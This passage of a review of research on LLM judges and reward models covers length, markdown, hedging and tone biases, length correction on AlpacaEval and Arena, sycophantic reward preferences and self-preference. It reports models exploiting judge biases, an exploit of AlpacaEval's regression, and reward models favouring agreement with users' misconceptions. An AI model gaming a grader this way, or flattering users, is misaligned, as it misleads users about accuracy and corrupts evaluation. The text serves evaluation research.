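The link between length and score may be weak on technical questions. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.15 between length and a judge's scores. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the smaller models trained for the task, but the judge did not score them higher.

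A benchmark's labels can also contain a length shortcut. RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, requires the correct answer in some pairs to be no longer than the wrong one, to try to control for length. According to Chen and colleagues, this reversed the pattern, so the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge that favors short answers therefore gains accuracy on the benchmark without assessing quality.

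One way around this is to split the accuracy figure. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better, minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is better. A hypothetical judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a length bias of 20 points on any benchmark. Its overall accuracy, however, would be 78% with RewardBench's mix of pairs and 83% on a benchmark where the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs. The split requires pairs with a known better answer, and it can mislead if the pairs where the shorter answer is better are also harder to judge.

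All of these tests check whether a verdict changes when it should not. Chen and colleagues argue that a good judge must also change its verdict when the content changes, and that a judge can have the first ability without the second. They made small edits to scientific claims, some of which changed only the wording while others made the claim broader or more certain than its evidence allowed. Seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the wording edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the others. A judge that pays little attention to the text could pass every padding test.

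*Judging the Judges* includes a check of this kind for length. It took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each to about 40% of its length, which removed real content. All five judges chose the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. This is weak evidence that Llama and the two Gemini models noticed the missing content, since a judge that simply preferred longer answers would do the same. The result is more informative for Claude and GPT-4o, which did not reward padding but still noticed missing content.

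### Markdown against plain prose

Markdown is the light markup that chat models use for headings, bold text and bullet points. *Judging the Judges* tested judges' preference for it with 50 pairs of answers that had the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and showed every pair in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. These scores were higher than the padding scores for every judge except Llama, whose markdown score was slightly lower.

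The preference for markdown depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude showed no preference and GPT-4o clearly preferred prose. Roughly this pattern would be expected if markdown helps readers follow a calculation but gets in the way of a story, so the scores alone do not show that the judges were wrong.

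To test this, two people read 30 of the pairs with the formatting displayed and chose the version they would rather read and use. One was the paper's author and the other a volunteer. They picked markdown 63% and 50% of the time, or 57% on average, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. The judges saw the same 30 pairs:

| Who chose | Markdown | Plain prose |
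|---|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

The remaining verdicts were ties. Llama called about a quarter of the pairs ties and chose prose in only one of 30, so its 73% understates how one-sided it was. With so few pairs and people, the human average could plausibly lie between 44% and 70%. The figures for both Gemini models and Claude are above that range. Llama's 73% is also above it, but close enough that a larger human study could change the result.

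Because the two answers in each pair had the same content, the test shows how a judge chooses when only the formatting differs, not how often markdown would outweigh a real difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the answer with worse content, but they don't report how often this happens. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the more assertive of two correct answers in 1,276 of 1,280 cases, but that assertiveness almost never overrode correctness when the model had a reference answer.

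A judge's preference can change a generator even if it only breaks ties. If training rewards the winner of each comparison, and markdown wins whenever two answers are equally good, the generator learns to write markdown, although the judge has never picked a worse answer because of its formatting.

### Correcting for length by regression

A benchmark can try to remove the length preference from its results without changing the judge. AlpacaEval asks each model to answer 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compares every answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much length affects this score by asking one version of GPT-4 Turbo to answer as concisely as possible, and then in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and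 64.3% when detailed.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It starts with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the judge prefers the model's answer:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(model term + length term + prompt term)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The model term stands for how good the model is, and the prompt term allows for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. The length term is

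φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's choices vary with length for this model. Tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1, so an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's gains almost nothing from more words. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recompute the probability for every prompt and average the results.

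Suppose a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on 75% of prompts and shorter by the same amount on the rest. It wins 60% of the prompts where its answer is longer and 20% of those where its answer is shorter, so its ordinary win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Without the prompt term, the regression fits these figures with a model term of −0.49 and a length term of +0.90 for the longer answers and −0.90 for the shorter ones, since logistic(−0.49 + 0.90) is 60% and logistic(−0.49 − 0.90) is 20%. Setting the length term to zero gives a win rate of logistic(−0.49), or 38%.

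The length correction made the benchmark much harder to game. With it, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. An older GPT-4 model with short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The models that lost the most places were open models trained on learned rewards, which is consistent with their having learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

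The method assumes that the length term captures only the judge's preference for length. In the example, if the model padded its long answers and the judge rewarded the padding, 38% is the fairer figure. But if the model wrote more on the prompts where it had more to offer, and the judge preferred those answers because they were more complete, the correction removes 12 points that the model earned. The regression can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only lengths and verdicts, which are the same in both.

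The error can also run in the other direction, and Dubois and colleagues showed how to exploit it. They took answers from GPT-4 and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model won just 3.7% of the time because the shortened answers were useless, but the regression attributed the losses to a bias against short answers and estimated that the model would win 25.9% of the time at equal length. A mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute a difference to the model before attributing it to length, lowered the estimate to 12.2%, still more than three times the true win rate.

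### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry regression to users' votes. The regression estimates one strength per model. In August 2024, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four style features to it: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each enters as a difference between the two answers. They divide the length difference by the sum of the two lengths, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02 and 40 against 20 as 0.33. The regression estimates a weight for each feature together with the strengths, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

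Length had a far larger weight than any of the markdown features. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the regression to include emoji count and how positive or negative an answer sounds.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each model from that model's own long and short answers, while the Arena estimates one weight per feature from all the votes together. The Arena therefore applies the same length correction to a model that pads its answers as to one whose long answers users reward for their substance. Because the Arena's voters are people, its correction also removes something that users liked, whereas AlpacaEval's removes a bias of its language-model judge.

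Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. They give the example of a reasoning question on which one model writes out its steps. The steps make the answer longer and also more likely to be right, so the regression may count part of that improvement as an effect of length. Li and colleagues suggest randomised trials to address this. A regression on existing answers cannot substitute for a trial unless it includes every factor that correlates with both length and quality.

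### Whether readers want the same things

Many readers want structure and detail, as in the example of the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, and headings make a long answer easier to search. On this view, a judge that favours such answers correctly predicts readers' reactions, and correcting for length or formatting makes the evaluation worse.

Comparing the judges with people is the most direct test of this objection, and the results partly support it. Annotators in PRIMEAPE chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9%, so most of the judges' preference for length matches what readers wanted. The gap averages 4.7 points, or 6.5 without three small judges that often failed to return a usable verdict. In Hindi, annotators chose the longer answer 77% of the time and the judges 74%. The judges' preference for length is too strong in some languages and about right or slightly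 too weak in others.

The objection is weaker for truthfulness and safety, where length should not matter and a wish for detail does not explain a preference for longer answers. Mikhailov and colleagues asked separately which answer was more truthful and which was less harmful. A longer answer may be more useful, but it has more room for false statements. Yet eleven of the twelve judges chose the longer answer as more truthful more often than the annotators did, and all twelve did so for safety. When annotators saw no difference in truthfulness and a judge did, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time.

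Human choices are an imperfect standard. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. If annotators overrate length as well, the excess of 4.7 points understates the judges' bias. In PRIMEAPE, one annotator labelled each comparison and a second person only reviewed it, so we don't know how much two readers would have agreed.

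Evidence on AlpacaEval, which comes from a different set of people, also suggests that the judge favors length more than human voters do. Arena voters like long answers, and Dubois and colleagues did not correct their votes for length, but removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts still brought its ranking closer to the voters' ranking.

Judges seem to differ from human readers more on formatting than on length. On the 30 pairs with identical content, four judges chose markdown more often than humans did, by 17 to 40 points, while the average excess for length in PRIMEAPE was 4.7 points. The size of this difference is uncertain because the figures come from different kinds of test and the markdown comparison used two readers. Length influenced Arena voters much more than markdown did. A generator trained on judges' verdicts may therefore write more headings and bullet points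 than one trained on users' votes.

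## Confident tone and hedging

Unlike removing headings, removing "I think" from an answer changes what it claims. Hedges, such as "I think", "possibly" or "I'm not sure, but", lower the confidence a sentence expresses, and strengtheners, such as "certainly" or "I'm 100% sure", raise it. Linguists call both epistemic markers, and a plain statement has neither. These markers do not determine whether a sentence is true. For example, "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" is wrong, while "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila" is right.

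In a game devised by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) for *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants saw a question about an obscure capital and the opening words of an AI assistant's answer, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain answers and those that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time, and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

In a longer version, participants saw whole answers, gaining a point for relying on a right one and losing a point for relying on a wrong one. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, people chose correctly in 97% of rounds. When five wrong answers among the first 20 came with strengtheners, people chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in 86% of the next 30, although the markers were accurate by then. After five needlessly hedged right answers, they recovered to 98%.

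A grader's bias on tone therefore matters more than a bias toward headings, which makes answers more cluttered. A grader that marks down hedges trains the generator to drop the words readers use to decide what to check.

### Whether hedges match a model's confidence

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, Claude and LLaMA-2 families. Only 5% of the answers contained an epistemic marker by default. When the researchers requested markers, 65% did, and six of the nine models used strengtheners significantly more often than hedges. Strengthened answers were right more often than hedged ones (53% against 32%, with 25% expected from guessing), but nearly half of the strengthened answers were wrong.

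Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested a weaker requirement on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's "perhaps" can be informative even if people use the word differently, as long as the model uses it consistently. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more replies to the same question and had a judge count how many contradicted the sentence. If 3 of 10 replies contradict it, the confidence is 0.7. Averaging the confidence over every sentence that contains "perhaps" gives the confidence that the word stands for.

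These averages carried over fairly well to new questions of the same kind, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, but on other kinds of question the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Different markers also corresponded to similar levels of confidence, so a reader could learn little from which hedge a model chose. The models ranked the markers in much the same order from task to task, but largely because of the contrast between marked and unmarked sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unmarked sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

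The presence of a hedge is the most dependable part of the signal, and a grader that penalizes hedging removes it. The method measures whether wording matches the model's consistency, not whether the answer is true, so a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample counts as confident.

Hedging varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of GPT-4o's epistemic markers in Japanese were hedges, while strengtheners made up 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English. A grader with a fixed penalty for hedges would therefore mark down Japanese answers more often than Mandarin ones.

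### Doubt in preference data and reward models

Zhou and colleagues looked for the stage of training that made models sound confident. The base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 produced more hedges than strengtheners, and the versions trained on human feedback did the reverse. A GPT-3 model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training still produced more hedges than strengtheners, which suggests that preference training caused the change.

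A public reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored openings such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, so the scores reflected only the wording. Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a person prefers the plain one.

As with length, that reward model amplified a much weaker lean in its preference data. Annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They also chose plain texts slightly more often than strengthened ones, so they disliked hedging but did not favor added certainty. Some of their dislike may have been fair, because hedged answers are wrong more often and raters who want correct answers will reject more of them.

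Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ruled out this explanation by holding the answer fixed. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions with known answers. A fair reward model that can answer the question should score the four possibilities in this order:

plain and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ plain and wrong

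The tests covered five reward models, including one from OpenAssistant. The first two columns of figures are for MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the last is the average over all four sets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated plainly | Hedged right answer beats a plain wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 38% | 46% | 9 points |
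| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3% | 31% | 31 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6% | 56% | 23 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28% | 57% | 23 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2% | 46% | 27 points |

Three of the five reward models scored a hedged right answer below a plain wrong one more than half the time. One of these, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The four newer models lost more accuracy than the old OpenAssistant model, partly because that model was near chance on some of the questions and had less accuracy to lose.

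The penalty hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, the four newer models preferred the plain version of a right answer 96–100% of the time when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 82–99% of the time when they had not. Fein and colleagues also had each model label its confidence in an answer as "low", "medium" or "high". The correlation between the label and whether the model had found the right answer ranged from almost zero to 0.35.

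### Verdict switches in EMBER

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests judges in the same way. Its question-answering part has 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Newbing, each with a reference answer and a human verdict on correctness. GPT-4o added one of the 20 most common strengtheners or hedges to each answer, and people checked that the results read naturally. A judge then marked the plain, strengthened and hedged versions as correct or incorrect.

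The instruction-following part has 823 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each answer can be plain, strengthened or hedged, and the judge saw all nine combinations of each pair in both orders. The verdict switch rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's verdict on the plain version. The table gives this rate for pairs in which only the right answer is strengthened or hedged.

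| Judge | GPT-4's right answer, hedged | GPT-4's right answer, strengthened | Pair, right answer hedged | Pair, right answer strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4% | 5.1% | 30.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.2% | 1.2% | 16.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.8% | 7.3% | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 2.7% | 5.6% | 3.0% |

In the pairs, every judge was less accurate when the right answer had a strengthener and more accurate when the wrong one did. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy more than strengthening it did. Judges thus preferred plain wording to strengthened wording, and strengthened wording to hedged wording.

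Stronger judges were mostly more robust, but GPT-4o was a large exception. It changed its verdict on about a fifth of GPT-4's right answers when they contained a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer. Nearly all of these changes went from correct to incorrect (19.4 points, against 0.4 in the other direction), so they were not noise. Small rates need more caution, because EMBER does not subtract the verdicts that would change if the same test were repeated. GPT-4 Turbo's 3.8% rate for strengtheners, for example, was 1.9 points in each direction, which looks like chance.

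Hedges also made judges stricter on wrong answers. Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 13% when they were hedged, while GPT-4o accepted 18% and 11%. A generator that never hedges therefore raises the judge's false-positive rate, even if its factual claims stay the same.

A judge without a reference answer could reasonably mark hedged answers down somewhat, since a hedge is weak evidence of error. That reasoning doesn't apply to EMBER's question-answering judges, which had reference answers. Hedging barely affected people given the same task. Nine annotators marked 100 items and agreed with the human labels 87.3% of the time on plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

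Hedging can reverse a judge's ranking of two models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone cut its win rate to 22.8%. This is an extreme case, since real models do not hedge every answer, but a model taught to admit doubt would score lower on a benchmark that uses such a judge.

### Emotional tone and cited authority

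More recently, Lukassen and colleagues reran the tests from CALM, a catalogue of judge biases, on seven language-model judges (two from 2024 and five from 2026) and eight typed decision models. One test rewrote an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone without changing its conclusion. For example, an angry solution to an arithmetic problem about two cars opens "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

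Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. Most cues overturned a typed decision model's verdict only when the model was unsure, but emotional tone also overturned confident verdicts. Language-model judges from 2026 reacted to emotional tone at least as much as those from 2024. Tone can sway verdicts on safety as well as quality.

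This is weak evidence about confidence. The angry solution sounds very sure of itself, with phrases like "obviously" and "end of story", but the main results pool it with the other three tones. The rewrites may also have changed how clear the answers were.

Judges in the original CALM study tended to trust an answer with a citation, real or not. To test the effect of authority, Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo invent a book, a web address or a quotation for each answer. Unexpectedly, the typed decision models marked the cited answer down. Their median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The citation also biased the 2026 language-model judges when it was on the better answer.

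Some of the judges' distrust of citations is sensible. One invented source credits Nelson Mandela with explaining in 1994 that a bird's last step is to leave its nest. A test with real citations would show whether judges distrust sources in general or only implausible ones. CALM had added its citations to the worse answer, so a judge that simply penalized citations would look accurate, as happens with padding.

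### Agreement that sounds convincing

Confident writing can also make a false belief look well supported. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Some replies corrected the user in one sentence, some also explained the correction, and some agreed convincingly. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, the researchers sampled 4,096 of them for each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

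The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a reply that agreed with a user's misconception to one that corrected it without explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose agreement 45% of the time. The 95% figure is probably partly due to length and detail, because the unexplained correction gave no reasons. The 45% figure is better evidence of a preference for agreement, because both replies gave reasons.

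Crowd workers, who could not look anything up and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so more labels from such workers would not remove the problem.

Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to agree with users, then used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of 4,096 replies. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply still endorsed the false belief about 75% of the time. A hypothetical grader that always preferred truthful replies would have cut this to about 25%.

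Across 15,000 pairs of replies that people compared, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply they preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the odds by more than about 6 points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) rechecked the role of agreement on three preference datasets and found it more limited. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but the two replies were often equally validating, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

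Newer reward models still have the weakness. Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer. The models then scored the suggested answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases.

Training a generator towards a pleasant tone can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on warmer rewrites of ordinary replies. Wrong answers became 7.4 percentage points more likely on average, and the gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Two of the models, when fine-tuned on cold rewrites instead, did about as well as before or better.

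### When a bold guess pays

A hypothetical scoring table illustrates how a grader's treatment of hedges changes what a generator learns. The careful grader follows the fair order of Fein and colleagues, the second scores only correctness, and the third deducts half a point for any hedge.

| Answer | Careful grader | Correctness only | Penalises hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stated plainly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
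| Right, hedged | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, stated plainly | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the generator has a 40% chance of being right. Under the careful grader, a plain guess earns 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.10 on average and a hedged one earns 0.28. Under the grader that penalises hedges, the plain guess earns 0.40 and the hedged one −0.10. In general, with p for the chance of being right, a plain answer earns more than a hedged one when

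p × (plain right − hedged right) > (1 − p) × (hedged wrong − plain wrong)

With the careful grader, a confident answer scores better on average than a hedged one only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above 62.5%, so the generator does best by hedging when it is unsure. With the grader that penalises hedges, the confident answer scores better at every value of p, because hedging never raises the score. Yet this grader always scores a right answer above a wrong one, so a benchmark of correctness would not detect the penalty. The reward models that score a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one penalise hedging even more.

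Under the training formula from earlier, with β at 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 multiplies the weight of every hedged answer by e^−1, or 0.37. A model that starts out hedging 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones would hedge 8% and 36% after training. The share of wrong answers stated plainly would rise from 40% to 64%, and Zhou's participants did not check answers of this kind. Stated confidence can also rise as a side effect when developers penalise length.

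*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone does not push a model toward stating more or less confidence, because it does not depend on stated confidence. The paper also analyses rewards that depend on both the outcome and a confidence the model states as a number. One of them is highest, on average, when the number equals the chance of being right. In its simplest version, a model with a 40% chance of being right averages 0.18 if it states 40% and −0.08 if it states 100%. This reward is still lopsided, since the same model averages 0.11 if it overstates its chance by 30 points and 0.09 if it understates it by 30 points.

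### Rewarding confidence or punishing doubt

Most of the evidence suggests that graders penalise hedging but do not reward confident wording. Strengtheners lowered scores in EMBER's pairs and in the OpenAssistant reward model, and annotators did not favour them either. The main contrary finding is that GPT-4o-mini nearly always chose the more assertive of two correct answers in Datta and Baitalik's tests. That result alone does not show whether the judge favoured assertive wording or penalised the weaker wording.

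How the newest judges respond to hedges and strengtheners is less certain. EMBER's five judges date from 2023 and 2024. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on hedges but not strengtheners, and Lukassen and colleagues tested judges from 2026 on emotion and citations but not on hedges or strengtheners.

People trusted a plain statement as much as one that began "I'm certain", so by penalizing doubt a grader can produce a generator whose mistakes sound sure, even if it doesn't reward expressions of certainty.

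## Judges that favour their own writing

Zheng and colleagues (2023) had too little data to settle whether judges favour their own answers. Researchers now have plenty, but a judge that prefers its own answer may simply be right. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judge the same pairs of answers, one written by each model. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time, and a panel of three other judges picked Qwen's 54.5% of the time. Compared with Llama, Qwen seems to favour itself slightly, but compared with the panel, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 percentage points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5.

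An estimate of self-preference therefore needs a standard of quality from outside the judge, and the result depends heavily on which standard researchers choose.

### Human votes as the standard

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena and had eight of the competing models judge the pairs. Their score is the judge's rate of agreement with people who preferred its own answer, minus its rate of agreement with people who preferred the other answer. A judge that agrees equally often in both cases scores 0. GPT-4 had the highest score:

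| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People chose GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People chose the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its answers and 42.5% of the votes against them, which gives a score of 0.52. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects before listing some, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only the list. The voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

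An unbiased judge can still get a high score, because voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs and sometimes made mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 95% of the 2,238 pairs, and voters pick the worse answer 8% of the time. They would then cast about 273 votes against GPT-4, 170 of them by mistake. A perfect judge would agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 38% of the votes against it, for a score of 0.62. By the same reasoning, an unbiased judge whose own answers usually lose would score below zero, which may partly explain why three small open models did.

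### Unrelated judges as the standard

Other judges can provide the baseline for measuring a judge's bias if the comparison is set up correctly. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers to 194 prompts, covering every pair of families in both orders. No model judged its own answers, so the experiment measures how much judges prefer answers from other models in their own family. Each comparison divides one point between the two answers, and a family's support is its average share.

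Comparing a judge's support for its own model family with other judges' support for that family is a better measure of self-preference than comparing it with the judge's support for other families.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the other families | Gap | Other judges' support for this family | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 | 54.4% | +7.6 |
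| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | +5.6 | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | +5.7 | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | +7.6 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.) Qwen and Yi favour related models by the same amount once the other judges' ratings are taken into account. Without that adjustment, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest.

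Even the better calculation probably overstates the favour somewhat, because any points a judge adds to its own family's support come from that family's opponents. If a judge adds 5 points, each rival family loses 5 points in one of the three match-ups that this judge scores for it, or 1.7 points on average. This widens the measured gap, so the average gap of 6.7 points would correspond to about 5 points of real favour if every judge favours only its own family. That is still large compared with the differences that rankings depend on. Among the top ten models on one AlpacaEval leaderboard, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 points.

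In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues define a judge's bias towards its own writing as the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate they get from a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent, the bias was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the panel gave the larger model 66% of the wins and human annotators gave it 63%, but the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74 of the pairs.

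Some researchers conclude that larger models favour themselves less, but a weak judge can get a high self-preference score by guessing. If the panel gives a tiny model 8% of the wins and the tiny model picks at random, it gives itself 50%. The 42-point gap counts as self-preference, even though the model doesn't favour its own text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, report that Roytburg and colleagues attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer is better.

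### Tasks with known answers

An answer key identifies the correct solution without relying on voters or other judges. When only one of two solutions to a mathematics problem is correct, a judge's preference for its own solution does harm only if that solution is wrong. Suppose a judge picks its own solution in 90 of 100 pairs where only its own is correct, and in 30 of 100 pairs where only the other is correct. If an unrelated judge picks the wrong solution in 10 of the second 100 pairs, the first judge's excess error rate is 20 percentage points. A raw self-preference rate would mix the 30 errors with the 90 correct choices.

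According to Chae and colleagues, a 2025 study by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but largely because those answers are objectively better. The evidence suggests that self-preference is stronger on subjective qualities such as tone, which have no answer key.

### PRIMEAPE's estimate

In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues combine human labels with unrelated judges. For each judge and a related generator, they calculate

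(judge's preference for the generator − people's preference) − (control judges' preference − people's preference)

The controls are six judges from other model families. In an invented example, GPT-5 prefers a related model's answers in 64% of comparisons and people prefer them in 50%, an excess of 14 points. The controls prefer the related model's answers in 50% of the comparisons they judged, and people prefer them in 46% of those comparisons, an excess of 4 points. Subtracting the controls' excess from GPT-5's gives an estimate of 10 points for how much GPT-5 favours the related model.

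If everyone judged the same comparisons, the two human figures would cancel, leaving only the difference between the judge and the controls. The human labels affect the estimate only when the sets differ, which can happen when some judges fail to return usable verdicts. The estimate therefore relies more on the controls than it first appears, and two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were among the least reliable judges in the benchmark. Unreliable controls may underrate a strong generator, which would make judges related to it look biased.

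| Judge | English answers | Answers in six other languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +11.0 (GPT-4) | +5.3 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.0 (GPT-4) | +10.0 (its own) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.3 (Claude 3 Opus) | +7.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.3 (Llama 3 70B) | −3.2 (its own) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +6.2 (Llama 3 70B) | −1.3 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 (Llama 3 70B) | +5.3 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

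Nine of the twelve estimates are positive, and only the −1.3 is small enough to be due to chance. Across the pairs, the estimate averages +5.7 points for overall quality, +5.3 for naturalness and +1.7 for safety. GPT-4o-mini overrates its own answers and underrates GPT-4's, so shared ancestry alone does not predict the direction. But these two figures come from different languages, so the design cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the generator.

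### Judges that underrate their own answers

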